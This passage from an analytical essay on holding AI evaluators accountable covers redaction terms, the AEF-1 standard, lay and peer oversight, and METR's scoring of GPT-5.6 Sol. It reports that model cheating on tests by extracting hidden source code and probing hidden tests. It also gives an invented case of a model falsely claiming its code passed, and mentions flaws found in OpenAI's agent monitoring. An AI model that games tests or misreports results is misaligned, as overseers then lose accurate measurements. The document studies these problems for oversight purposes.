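The other restriction on Transluce may matter more. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models. The public report will therefore include results only for released models, which other researchers can already test to some extent as customers. Transluce will still add information those researchers cannot get, because it can review OpenAI's own tests and read the models' raw reasoning. However, if it finds that an internal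 model behaves much worse than the released ones, it will tell the committee but cannot publish the finding.

Apollo's attestation rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer says that OpenAI switched off a monitoring tool for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the records itself or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

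The rule gives some protection against publishing one employee's mistake or grudge as fact, and a careful newspaper would also want a second source. But a newspaper would not normally need that source to be the company it was investigating, and Apollo can find its own proof only in records that OpenAI lets it see. The right to report a refusal partly makes up for this, because a reader who learns that OpenAI would not confirm a statement about monitoring at least knows to question OpenAI about it.

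The September open letter from researchers, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for firmer terms than either pilot has. Evaluators would have full editorial control and narrower non-disclosure agreements. Developers could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety, and would have a limited time to do so. Evaluators could also explain where they disagreed with each other or with the company's employees.

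Transluce can communicate directly with the Safety and Security Committee, which comes close to meeting another of the letter's conditions, prompt and unfiltered communication with boards. But Transluce's published terms set no time limit on redaction and allow it for a broader range of reasons than the letter does.

### The summer review

METR and Redwood agreed to much tighter limits on their review of OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but the two groups could publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The Straits Times reports that, unlike in some previous evaluations, the groups could not disclose redactions independently.

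There was a reasonable case for keeping the long report private, since a detailed description of how a company monitors its AI agents could help someone evade the monitoring. METR and Redwood said they had not intended the pilot to provide full public transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The exercise could help OpenAI find its own weaknesses without a public report.

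It is harder to see why the existence of the redactions had to be confidential. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a note that OpenAI had removed two paragraphs for security reasons. The arrangement also differs from the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters in October, under which evaluators can disclose whether OpenAI made major redactions. The review took place before OpenAI published its September principles, and METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. The terms of the November pilots are better in this respect.

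### Saying what is missing

When a developer redacts an evaluator's report, the evaluator might say only that the developer removed something. It might also describe the kind of material removed, say whether the conclusions would read differently with it included, or admit that readers can no longer check them. A correct conclusion can still be impossible to check, so readers who are told only that "this did not affect our conclusions" don't know whether they can verify those conclusions themselves.

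METR's evaluation of GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, shows how specifically an evaluator can describe what was removed from its report. In an online comment, METR's Lucas Sato listed the removed material: details and wording from a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of it had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still had to take his word for this, but they knew what kind of evidence was missing and could ask for more next time. Sato thought the developer's review was reasonable because METR had not intended the report as a "robust formal oversight artifact". By the same reasoning, a report that a company or government uses for formal oversight should probably meet a higher standard.

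METR began its post on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack with a general assurance that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted" (quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). The assurance is useful because it covers the whole text. If someone later found an important omission that METR had not marked, they could show that the assurance was false, and METR's reputation would suffer.

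An invented example shows why these notes matter. Suppose an evaluator checks whether a coding model admits when its software has failed a test. In 36 of 400 failures (9%), the model claims that the software worked. It makes 30 of these false claims in the 100 cases where the instructions mention a deadline (30%) and only 6 in the other 300 (2%).

If the evaluator publishes everything, readers can examine the 36 transcripts and disagree with its conclusions. Someone might decide that 10 of the transcripts show honest confusion, which would lower the overall rate to 6.5%. Other researchers could repeat the test if the model is on sale. A business that wants to use the model for urgent work would learn that the 9% average is badly misleading for that work.

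Now suppose the developer has the numbers and transcripts redacted. The evaluator reports that the model sometimes falsely claims success, and does so more often under time pressure. The evaluator also says that it withheld the figures at the developer's request and that its conclusion stands. Readers learn about the problem and when to expect it, but they can't tell whether the rate is 3% or 30%. They shouldn't assume the worst, because the company may routinely withhold such figures, but they can ask why a percentage needs to be secret.

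In the last version, the developer also removes the sentence about deadlines, and the evaluator is not allowed to mention any redaction. The report says only that the model sometimes falsely claims success. A reader would probably think that the finding was minor or that the evaluator's work was vague, and would have no reason to ask about deadlines. The evaluator would get the blame for the developer's omission.

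Hidden redactions can also damage trust in an evaluator's other reports, because readers who know that it sometimes agrees to hide redactions cannot be sure that an unmarked report is complete. METR and Redwood limited this harm by telling readers that they could not disclose the redactions to their summary, so those readers know that something may be missing, though not where.

### The AEF-1 standard

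Evaluators need a common way to report the conditions they worked under, or readers will struggle to compare their reports. The main attempt so far is a standard called AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". SecureBio used it to disclose its four-day test of Astra, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a first version of AEF-1 updated on 4 December 2025.

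The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include Transluce, METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, endorsed key provisions of the standard. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is the standard's first-named author and head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR. Evaluators therefore largely wrote the rules for describing their own independence. This is common in young professions, and evaluators know better than most people where developers apply pressure, but it is a reason to look closely at what the standard leaves out.

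Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the working conditions an evaluator needs. It needs enough technical access to put open-ended queries to the model and, ideally, to examine the model's internal workings. It needs enough computing power to adjust and repeat exploratory tests, since a single run of a fixed test doesn't let it follow up an odd result. It also needs enough time for a thorough assessment.

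Analytic autonomy, the condition most relevant to publication, means that the evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. A contract that lets the developer approve the final text seems hard to reconcile with this. Transluce's pilot is less clear, because Transluce has editorial control over what it writes but cannot write about some of the models it tests.

Section 2.2 requires that the company under assessment exercised no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this does not expressly bar control by a competitor, which may want a bad result as much as the developer wants a good one. His example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI's models and took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have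 to disclose it under section 2.4(3). Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Under section 2.4, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The question in section 2.4(5) is whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, has finished consulting for it, or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no.

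Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, and METR seems to have told its readers more than the question required, since he links to METR's own disclosures for the job talks. He also reports that a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a report that assessed OpenAI, and that his previous job did not appear in the AEF-1 checklist.

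Other fields have rules that would catch such ties. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart associations count ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion. They let a person with such a tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. AEF-1 could borrow the first rule by adding one question about recent and prospective work, which would take evaluators very little effort to answer. Bak-Coleman also criticises how AEF-1 treats family and friends, and donors with stakes in AI companies.

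He is harsher about the standard as a whole than these gaps justify. Without AEF-1, readers might never have learned how little time SecureBio had. But he is right that a completed checklist can make an evaluator look more independent than it is. He also notes that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation, and no list of questions could.

Adan and colleagues point to another limit of AEF-1. It applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes an evaluator with enough access to assess, so it does not show whether the evaluator could repeat the work on the next model. Authorship can also mislead readers about an evaluator's ability to do so. In a 2025 joint test by government institutes, Kenyan staff built tasks, translated test data and were credited as co-authors, but nothing in the published record indicates that Kenya ran the models itself.

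AEF-1 also depends on evaluators to fill it in honestly. The open letter's signatories cite it as a good example and say that such conditions still need more standardisation and enforcement.

### Good reasons to withhold information

Some information should stay out of public reports even when everyone involved is honest. In an article summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, so that others can trust and compare the results. But it would withhold test data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, and insights into how to get around a model's protections.

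Some of this material is itself dangerous. A list of questions that shows which steps towards a biological weapon a model can explain could help someone make one. Readers can understand that the model answered most of the questions correctly without seeing the list, so they lose relatively little when evaluators withhold it, though they cannot check whether the questions were any good.

Publishing a test can also spoil it. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a model that has seen the questions may score higher than it would on new ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the government institutes of ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. This secrecy need not be permanent, unlike secrecy about weapons. An evaluator could publish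 a few sample questions at first and the rest once it stops using the test.

The guide also recommends that evaluators document each change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. Evaluators could publish most of this without revealing the questions. Readers could then see, for instance, that a score doubled after the evaluator rewrote the instructions. But the guide covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out attempts to break through safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave and most of the problems specific to testing agents. Many of the most sensitive evaluations deal with these subjects.

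Governments have not settled what evaluators should share about tests for dangerous capabilities. UK AISI listed this as an open question in an account of the network's earlier discussions, because openness about methods can make those capabilities easier to reproduce.

Neither of these arguments supports secrecy for commercial reasons, although a single redaction can serve both safety and commercial interests. Evaluators could help readers by stating the reason for each redaction. Readers will probably accept "security" as a reason for leaving out an attack method, but they might well question "intellectual property" as a reason for leaving out a failure rate.

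### When no reader can check the evidence

Publication holds evaluators accountable best when some readers can test their claims, for example by repeating an experiment on a released model, examining the transcripts or finding errors in the statistics. Other readers benefit even if they never do this, because the evaluator knows that somebody might. If the evidence is confidential or comes from a model that only the developer can run, outsiders can't test the claims this way. They can still check whether the argument is consistent and whether the access the evaluator reports could support the conclusion, but not whether the evaluator interpreted the evidence correctly.

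Readers also cannot learn from redaction notes what an evaluator decided not to write. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. The worry was reasonable, and they deserve credit for admitting it. But readers cannot tell which sentences they softened, and OpenAI would not have needed to request any of the changes. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

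Sending the full text to a few trusted readers partly solves the problem. The Safety and Security Committee will be able to compare Transluce's public report with the complete findings. But if the committee notices that the public version is misleading, the public depends on the committee to say so.

Readers who can't see the evidence behind a report have to rely on the evaluator's reputation. Reputations are useful when people can learn from experience which evaluators do careful work. If outsiders can't discover an evaluator's mistakes, a careless evaluator can keep as good a reputation as a careful one.

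## Oversight of evaluators by people without technical expertise

A reader who doubts an evaluator's report can say so in public, but the evaluator does not have to reply. Lay oversight, which is supervision by people outside the profession or technical field they supervise, would put some members of the public in a stronger position. A teacher who sits on a committee that approves medical research is one example. A lay body with formal powers could demand documents from an evaluator, question its staff and decide on consequences. This would make it a forum in Bovens's full sense, but it is much less certain that it could use those powers well.

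### The democratic case

The argument for lay oversight begins with the risk that AI poses to the public. If a model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, patients suffer, including those who have never used AI and had no say in the model's release. Evaluators' findings influence release decisions, so patients have an interest in how evaluators work.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) made an early argument of this kind for frontier models, holding that decisions about training, releasing and using them affect society too much for developers to make alone. Reliable information would let users choose products and pressure developers, help civil society campaign for better rules, and help policymakers write them. The paper argues that developers cannot be the only source of this information, because they might misrepresent what they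 know, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, or avoid looking for problems.

In this scheme, evaluators are mainly a means of holding developers to account. The paper has much less on who holds the evaluators to account. An appendix recommends oversight mechanisms for evaluators, such as conflict-of-interest rules, but does not specify who should run them.

That question becomes more pressing if developers follow Anderljung and colleagues' other advice and give up some control over who evaluates them and for what pay, what the evaluators test and how, what access they get, and what happens to the results. Somebody else then has to make those decisions, and if the evaluator chooses what to test, a few dozen specialists may end up deciding which dangers anyone looks for. *Alignment Assemblies*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public consultations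 on technology, objects that choices such as "what constitutes appropriate risk" are now made by a small share of the people they are likely to affect.

Some of these choices are value judgements. An evaluator with four weeks might have to choose between testing whether a model helps hackers and testing whether it gives harmful advice to people with a mental illness. Specialists can estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but their training does not settle how to weigh a small chance of a disaster against frequent harm to individuals.

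The same problem arises when an evaluator describes its results. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 12 of 100 attempts. A statistician can calculate that the true rate probably lies between about 7% and 20%. But whether to call this "high risk" depends partly on whether it would be worse to delay a harmless product or to release a dangerous one.

I think this argument shows that the public has a claim to influence these choices, but not that a lay committee has to supervise evaluators.

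An elected government could make these decisions instead of evaluators, or an evaluator could consult the public before deciding what to test. Developers and regulators usually have more say than evaluators over how much risk is acceptable, so part of the public's complaint should be directed at them.

### The case against lay judgement

Opponents reply that lay overseers cannot tell good work from bad and will therefore judge evaluators by how confident or alarming they sound. A careless evaluator who declares a model safe might sound more competent than a careful one who reports finding no danger but says the test could easily have missed one. Alarm can be just as persuasive, since a frightening prediction is easier to remember than a list of limitations. If evaluators learned that a panel rewarded confidence or alarm, oversight would make their work worse.

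The collapse of the energy company Enron, whose outside auditors had failed to uncover and report its fraud, supports this worry. Anderljung and colleagues attribute the auditors' failure to their lack of independence, their incentives not to criticise the company and their formulaic standards, but also to "a lack of expertise and resources" on the committee that oversaw them. One case with several causes cannot show how much the committee's lack of expertise mattered. People from outside a profession may also understand its subject. Most members of the board that now oversees auditors of US public companies are not accountants, but they may still know a lot about finance.

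### Two evaluators who disagree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts more than the other without becoming an expert. A scientist assessing a colleague can use her own knowledge of the subject, but a novice has no opinions on it that he trusts enough to use, so he has to look for other evidence. Goldman discusses five kinds: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests, and their past record.

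Two hypothetical evaluators, Alder and Birch, test the same model. Alder reports that the model can break into a typical company's network without human help, but Birch reports that it cannot. A lay panel has to decide which evaluator to believe.

The panel could begin with Alder's and Birch's arguments. It can check the records to see whether Birch gave the model one attempt at each task, but it cannot check Alder's claim that one attempt is far too few. Goldman calls claims like Alder's esoteric because a novice cannot establish whether they are true, and expert arguments contain many of them. The panel can still observe how the debate goes. If Alder answers every criticism and Birch never explains the single attempt, Goldman would treat this as a fair but inconclusive sign that Alder knows more.

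He is warier of quick, smooth answers, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give without knowing much. A panel could reduce this problem by asking for written answers and giving both sides time to prepare them. Confidentiality is harder to address. If a contract forbids Birch from describing its test, Birch will lose the debate even if its work was excellent.

Suppose the panel then learns that other evaluators agree with Birch. Goldman uses probability to show why this might add nothing. Let H be Birch's claim that the model cannot carry out the attack. The weight of Birch's report depends on its likelihood ratio:

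P(Birch reports H | H is true) / P(Birch reports H | H is false)

If another evaluator, Cedar, agrees, the panel should multiply this by a second ratio:

P(Cedar reports H | Birch reports H, and H is true) / P(Cedar reports H | Birch reports H, and H is false)

If Cedar is as likely to agree with Birch when Birch is wrong as when Birch is right, the second ratio is 1 and Cedar's agreement adds no evidence. This can be true even if Cedar doesn't always agree with Birch.

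Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panel starts out 50% confident in H. Birch would report H in 80% of cases where it is true and 20% where it is false, a ratio of 4, so its report raises the panel's confidence to 80%. If Cedar also reports H, the effect depends on how independent its work was. If Cedar is equally reliable and ran entirely independent tests, the combined ratio is 16 and confidence rises to 94%. If Cedar merely reused Birch's test and would agree 90% of the time whether Birch was right or wrong, confidence stays at 80%. If Cedar checked some of the work, and would agree 90% of the time when Birch was right but 60% when it was wrong, confidence rises to 86%.

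In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general principle about experts who are not independent. He thinks the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Still, a second evaluator's agreement adds no evidence if that evaluator would agree equally often whether the first was right or wrong. Evaluators with a common funder may agree more often when the first is right, so the panel should usually discount their agreement rather than ignore it.

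Appraisals by third parties include academic degrees and professional accreditation. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, since those who award a qualification make sure that the candidate shares the methods and beliefs they consider basic. AI evaluation is a young field with no established licence to practise, so the panel would have to rely largely on recommendations. If Alder trained many of the people who recommend it, they are partly repeating Alder's opinion of itself.

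An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to assess. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to sponsor research on more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that their money changed anyone's conclusions, but it is still a good reason to ask who paid. If the developer pays Birch and a charity with no strong views on AI pays Alder, the panel has some reason to prefer Alder, though less if the charity's founder campaigns against AI.

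Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become easy to check later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, which anyone in the city will be able to check that day. Similarly, Alder might have warned that a certain trick would defeat a previous model's safeguards. If customers defeated them with that trick a week after release, the panel can count this in Alder's favour without understanding how Alder knew.

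Evaluators' track records are harder to assess than astronomers'. If a developer responds to a correct warning by strengthening its protections and no attack follows, the warning looks like a false alarm. Disasters are also rare, and some findings concern models that no outsider will use. Evaluators could make their track records more useful by publishing some predictions that people can check within weeks, such as how soon customers will get around a particular safeguard.

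### When the experts share an employer or a funder

Now suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar all depend on the same funder, or that most of their staff used to work for the same developer. Their agreement and their recommendations of one another become much weaker evidence. Their interests also no longer give the panel a reason to prefer one of them over the others. Goldman adds that a bias across a whole field is harder for a novice to notice than one expert's bias, because the other experts the novice consults may share it.

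Debate between evaluators who share a funder is less informative, since they may all be unwilling to raise a criticism that would embarrass the funder. Shared funding affects evaluators' past records least, because the funder cannot change whether customers broke a safeguard. But the panel would need to collect those records itself, or evaluators could show it only their successes.

Lay overseers would also usually have a harder task than the novice in Goldman's test, who can compare two experts, because a panel may have only one evaluator's report. Anderljung and colleagues recommend "adversarial audits", in which several independent teams try to bring out dangerous behaviour in the same model. They want to encourage evaluators to be more searching, but lay overseers would also benefit from hearing objections they could not have thought of themselves.

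### Sorting an evaluator's decisions

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) is drawn to citizens' assemblies but argues that supporting them in general does not settle which questions about AI they suit. The table applies the same caution to evaluators' decisions.

| Decision | Who can judge it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a conflict of interest is acceptable | Lay people | Full disclosure of money, past jobs and close relationships |
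| Which harms to examine first | Lay people | Expert advice on likelihood, severity and what a test can detect |
| Whether a report is clear | Lay people | The report itself |
| Whether the procedure was fair | Lay people | Written rules and a record of who did what |
| Whether the statistics support the conclusion | Experts | Data and methods |
| Whether the evaluator tested the model hard enough | Experts | Instructions, tools, transcripts and time spent |
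| How much risk is acceptable | Both | An expert estimate of the risk, then a public judgement about it |
| Whether to withhold a finding | Both | Expert advice on the danger of publication, and a view of what the public would lose |

It is particularly difficult for a lay person to judge whether an evaluator tested a model hard enough. If a model fails at a task 100 times, it may be incapable of the task, or the testers may have written poor instructions, withheld a tool that a real attacker would use, or stopped too early. A lay person can't tell from the failures alone which explanation is right. Anyone could see that SecureBio had too little time with Astra by AEF-1's standard, but only a specialist could say what SecureBio was likely to have missed.

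Joint decisions work best if experts and lay people answer different parts of the question. For example, if a planned test is too short, experts could explain what it would fail to detect. Lay people could then judge whether a partial answer would be useful or would falsely reassure the public.

An evaluator might call an awkward question "technical" to keep it away from lay overseers. The overseers would therefore need access to a second opinion from an expert the evaluator did not choose.

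### Lay seats on research ethics committees

Research ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, have combined technical and lay judgement for decades. They review studies on human beings before the studies begin, and their members have to consider both scientific questions and what a participant would find acceptable.

The number of lay seats on research ethics committees varies widely. *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research* compared the rules of four countries around 2010. England required lay people to make up one third of a committee, Finland required at least two lay members, and Canada required one community representative. The United States required committees of at least five members, including at least one non-scientist and at least one member with no ties to the institution.

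The American categories do not quite describe a lay person, since a retired surgeon from another town can qualify as unaffiliated with a hospital, and the hospital's own lawyer can qualify as a nonscientist. The World Health Organization's stricter definition excludes anyone with professional training in medicine or related fields and anyone affiliated with a research institution, according to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*. Under a similar definition for AI, a software engineer with no connection to any developer could be an independent member of a body overseeing AI evaluators, but not a lay member. The WHO also says that a committee should have enough lay members to influence its decisions.

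According to the Health Research Authority's *People like you review health and social care research studies*, UK research ethics committees have over 900 members, more than 280 of them lay, and lay members hold around a third of the chair and vice-chair posts. The chairs matter because formal votes seem to be uncommon. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, members said decisions come mostly from discussion, with a vote "if it comes to it", and some called the chair quite influential.

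Lay members of research ethics committees can get technical advice from the doctors and scientists who sit with them, but these are also the people they may need to disagree with. Some lay members read the participant information sheet before the scientific plan, as though they were deciding whether to take part. A lay reader of an AI evaluation could similarly start with the public summary and ask what it would lead an ordinary customer to believe.

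### Lay seats in medical regulation

Medical regulators give lay people power over a whole profession. The United Kingdom's General Medical Council, which registers doctors and sets their professional standards, has a governing council of six registered professionals and six lay members. According to the GMC's *Governance Handbook* (2026), the Privy Council, a formal part of the UK's government, appoints all twelve, including the chair, so the profession does not elect its own supervisors. UK law also rules out a lay majority.

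The twelve council members of the General Medical Council (GMC) share responsibility for its strategy and budget, and they can dismiss its chief executive. Most of this work does not require them to judge medical treatment. A separate service runs the hearings about individual doctors, under a committee with a chair, two lay members and two registered professionals. The Professional Standards Authority, which answers to Parliament, scrutinises the GMC. The GMC expects future reforms to replace its council with a board that includes its own executives.

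American state medical boards tend to have a smaller share of lay members. Wojcieszak (2021), in *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards*, found that public members held at least a quarter of the voting seats on nearly half of the boards. More than half of the public members had no measurable medical experience or background. Wojcieszak discusses whether they need such experience, especially in patient safety. Training would help them question doctors, but a board that recruited only public members with medical experience would lose some of the outside perspective they are there to provide.

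### Whether lay members change decisions

Most of the available studies look at how much lay members take part. Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 IRB meetings at large medical research centres for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012) and coded the transcripts to compare what different members did. They also interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Community members were seldom the primary reviewer, who leads the committee's examination of a study, and hesitated to take on that role. They were also less active than their colleagues as second or third reviewers.

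Lay members may concentrate on subjects where they feel qualified. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* (Allison, Abbott and Wichman, 2008), a survey at the US National Institutes of Health, found that nearly three-quarters of non-scientists considered the consent document their primary duty. Nearly all members, including scientists, agreed that non-scientists had a responsibility to help make research accountable to the public. The survey measured what members believed about the role, which may differ from what they did in practice.

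Poor preparation may explain some of the hesitation. *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect* describes an interview study in which only seven lay members (22%) had received a formal orientation. For some, that may have been only an hour's conversation with the chair and an administrator. Research by Lane, summarised by Georgia Tech, suggests that deference to experts may be another cause. Any IRB member has the right to question a proposal's scientific merit, but Lane doubts that non-experts use it as much as other members do.

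Evidence about outcomes is scarcer. NBER's *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* summarises an analysis of US medical boards by Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen. The boards disciplined about 0.06% of doctors a year in the mid-1960s and 0.14% in 1981, and the rate was much higher by the mid-1990s. Law and Hansen conclude that more public or political oversight might not make discipline any stricter, because the growth of managed care, in which insurers supervise treatment more closely, had already brought large reforms. This leaves open whether public members had made a difference earlier.

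None of these studies compares similar committees with and without lay members, so they don't show whether lay members change decisions. Meeting transcripts could also miss some of the influence lay members have, because a researcher who knows that a lay member will read the consent form may write it more clearly beforehand. Still, the studies give little reason to expect much from one untrained lay person among AI specialists. Lay overseers would probably do better if they had several seats, received training and led on questions such as conflicts of interest.

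### Public panels on what to test

A public panel can influence evaluation earlier, by choosing which harms to test for. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an attempt to do this with OpenAI, which agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. Over two weeks in June 2023, a representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked statements about what it would take for AI to be safe. They compared the statements two at a time and could add their own. Six participants later joined a discussion with OpenAI.

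The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote the five most popular. The top statement expressed a wish that people should fully understand AI and a worry about "over reliance on something they don't understand". The organisers had asked about risks to learn which evaluations to build, but oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific type of risk when the organisers grouped the statements by subject. Misuse ranked highest among the risks.

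The Collective Intelligence Project recommended new tests for overreliance on AI. Researchers could measure how often people accept the same false information from a model and from a person, and study whether long-term use weakens users' skills. These tests would be very different from the work on biological weapons or deceptive models that evaluators like SecureBio and Apollo are known for. This supports the democratic argument that the public and specialists may have different priorities.

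The winning statement combined two ideas, so some people may have voted for better understanding without caring much about overreliance. The organisers relied partly on the six-person discussion to interpret the result. They also removed statements they could not act on, including one that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. That was reasonable for a project about designing tests, but it meant participants could not use the vote to reject the technology.

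In its published reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations, but it promised no particular test and gave no date. It also pointed to its grants for public input into AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports on ten teams that it funded to design ways of involving the public in decisions about how AI should behave. But OpenAI had announced those grants in May 2023, a month before the panel met, so they could not have resulted from the panel's advice.

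Later assemblies have mostly dealt with AI policy in general. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a Swiss project in which 40 randomly selected citizens, aided by a survey of 734 residents, produced 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control. In spring 2026, 99 participants met in Edinburgh for a one-day stakeholder assembly, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a full citizens' assembly as a next step. Neither project was intended to decide what evaluators of frontier models should test.

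OpenAI's role in the 2023 panel was unusually clear because it had agreed to answer. But it could decide for itself whether its answer was adequate, and the participants had no later meeting at which to question it. Mixed bodies of experts and lay people, which some reformers propose for AI, could hold such follow-up meetings. A future panel could also ask evaluators to reply by a fixed date, saying which tests they would add and why they had rejected the others.

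## Review of evaluations by expert peers

In peer review, experts examine an evaluation, or an evaluator's general practice, without having taken part in the work. They can work out from the records whether an evaluator gave up on a test too early, while a lay panel that suspected this would have to ask someone else.

### What a peer can check

Peers would usually first ask whether a test measures what its name suggests. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person, so many readers assume that a model with a horizon of 11 hours can work alone for 11 hours. One of the measure's main authors corrected this in a January post for METR (2026), explaining that the horizon describes how much human labour a task takes, and that a model may need much less time, or more.

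Peers also examine how thoroughly the testers drew out the model's abilities. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, a model can use up to a million tokens (fragments of text) per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, once the model reaches 660,000 tokens, it has to submit an answer in its next message. A lay reader can see that there is a limit, but only someone who knows both mathematics and language models can read the transcripts and judge whether a higher limit would have raised the score.

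Checking the scoring takes similar knowledge, since an automatic marker can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. A statistician can tell whether a result depends on a handful of tasks, or on a formula that fits the data badly. A peer can also check whether the conclusion follows from the results. For example, a model that fails a test of writing malicious software may still be dangerous to a company's network if it is good at stealing passwords.

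### Four forms of review

Reviewers can answer different questions depending on what they receive.

| Form | What reviewers receive | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | The draft, the methods, the results and ideally the confidential evidence | Comments the evaluator can act on before anyone relies on the report |
| Replication | The tasks, instructions and tools, and access to the same version of the model | A second result to compare with the first |
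| Re-analysis of data | A record of every attempt, the scoring rules and the code | New estimates from the same attempts |
| Review of general practice | A sample of past evaluations, written procedures and interviews with staff | A judgement on how reliable the organisation's work is, and a list of faults to correct |

Replication can catch a chance result, but a second team repeating a badly designed test may get the same wrong answer. Re-analysis is cheap and quick because nobody has to run the model again, but reviewers cannot learn from it how the model would have performed with better instructions. Only review before publication can stop a mistake from reaching the people who decide on a release. Review of an evaluator's general practice, which accounting firms already undergo, can find habits that no single report would reveal, such as always stopping after one attempt.

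### METR's three estimates for one model

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single scoring decision can matter. METR found that the model cheated on its suite of software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

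METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it discarded them or counted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

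The estimates differ so widely because of how METR calculates a horizon. METR (2026) explains the method in a March note. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose β is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would then complete 81% of one-hour tasks and 36% of 30-hour tasks. A model with a horizon of 270 hours would complete 79% of 30-hour tasks.

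None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so an estimate of 270 hours depends on extending the curve to tasks at least nine times as long. When the curve is extended that far, a small change in the success rate on the longest tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It cheats on 6, solves 8 of the others and fails 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Even discarding those attempts requires assuming that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. The 57% figure is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, and the 40% figure is too low if it cheats because a shortcut is quicker than work it could have done properly.

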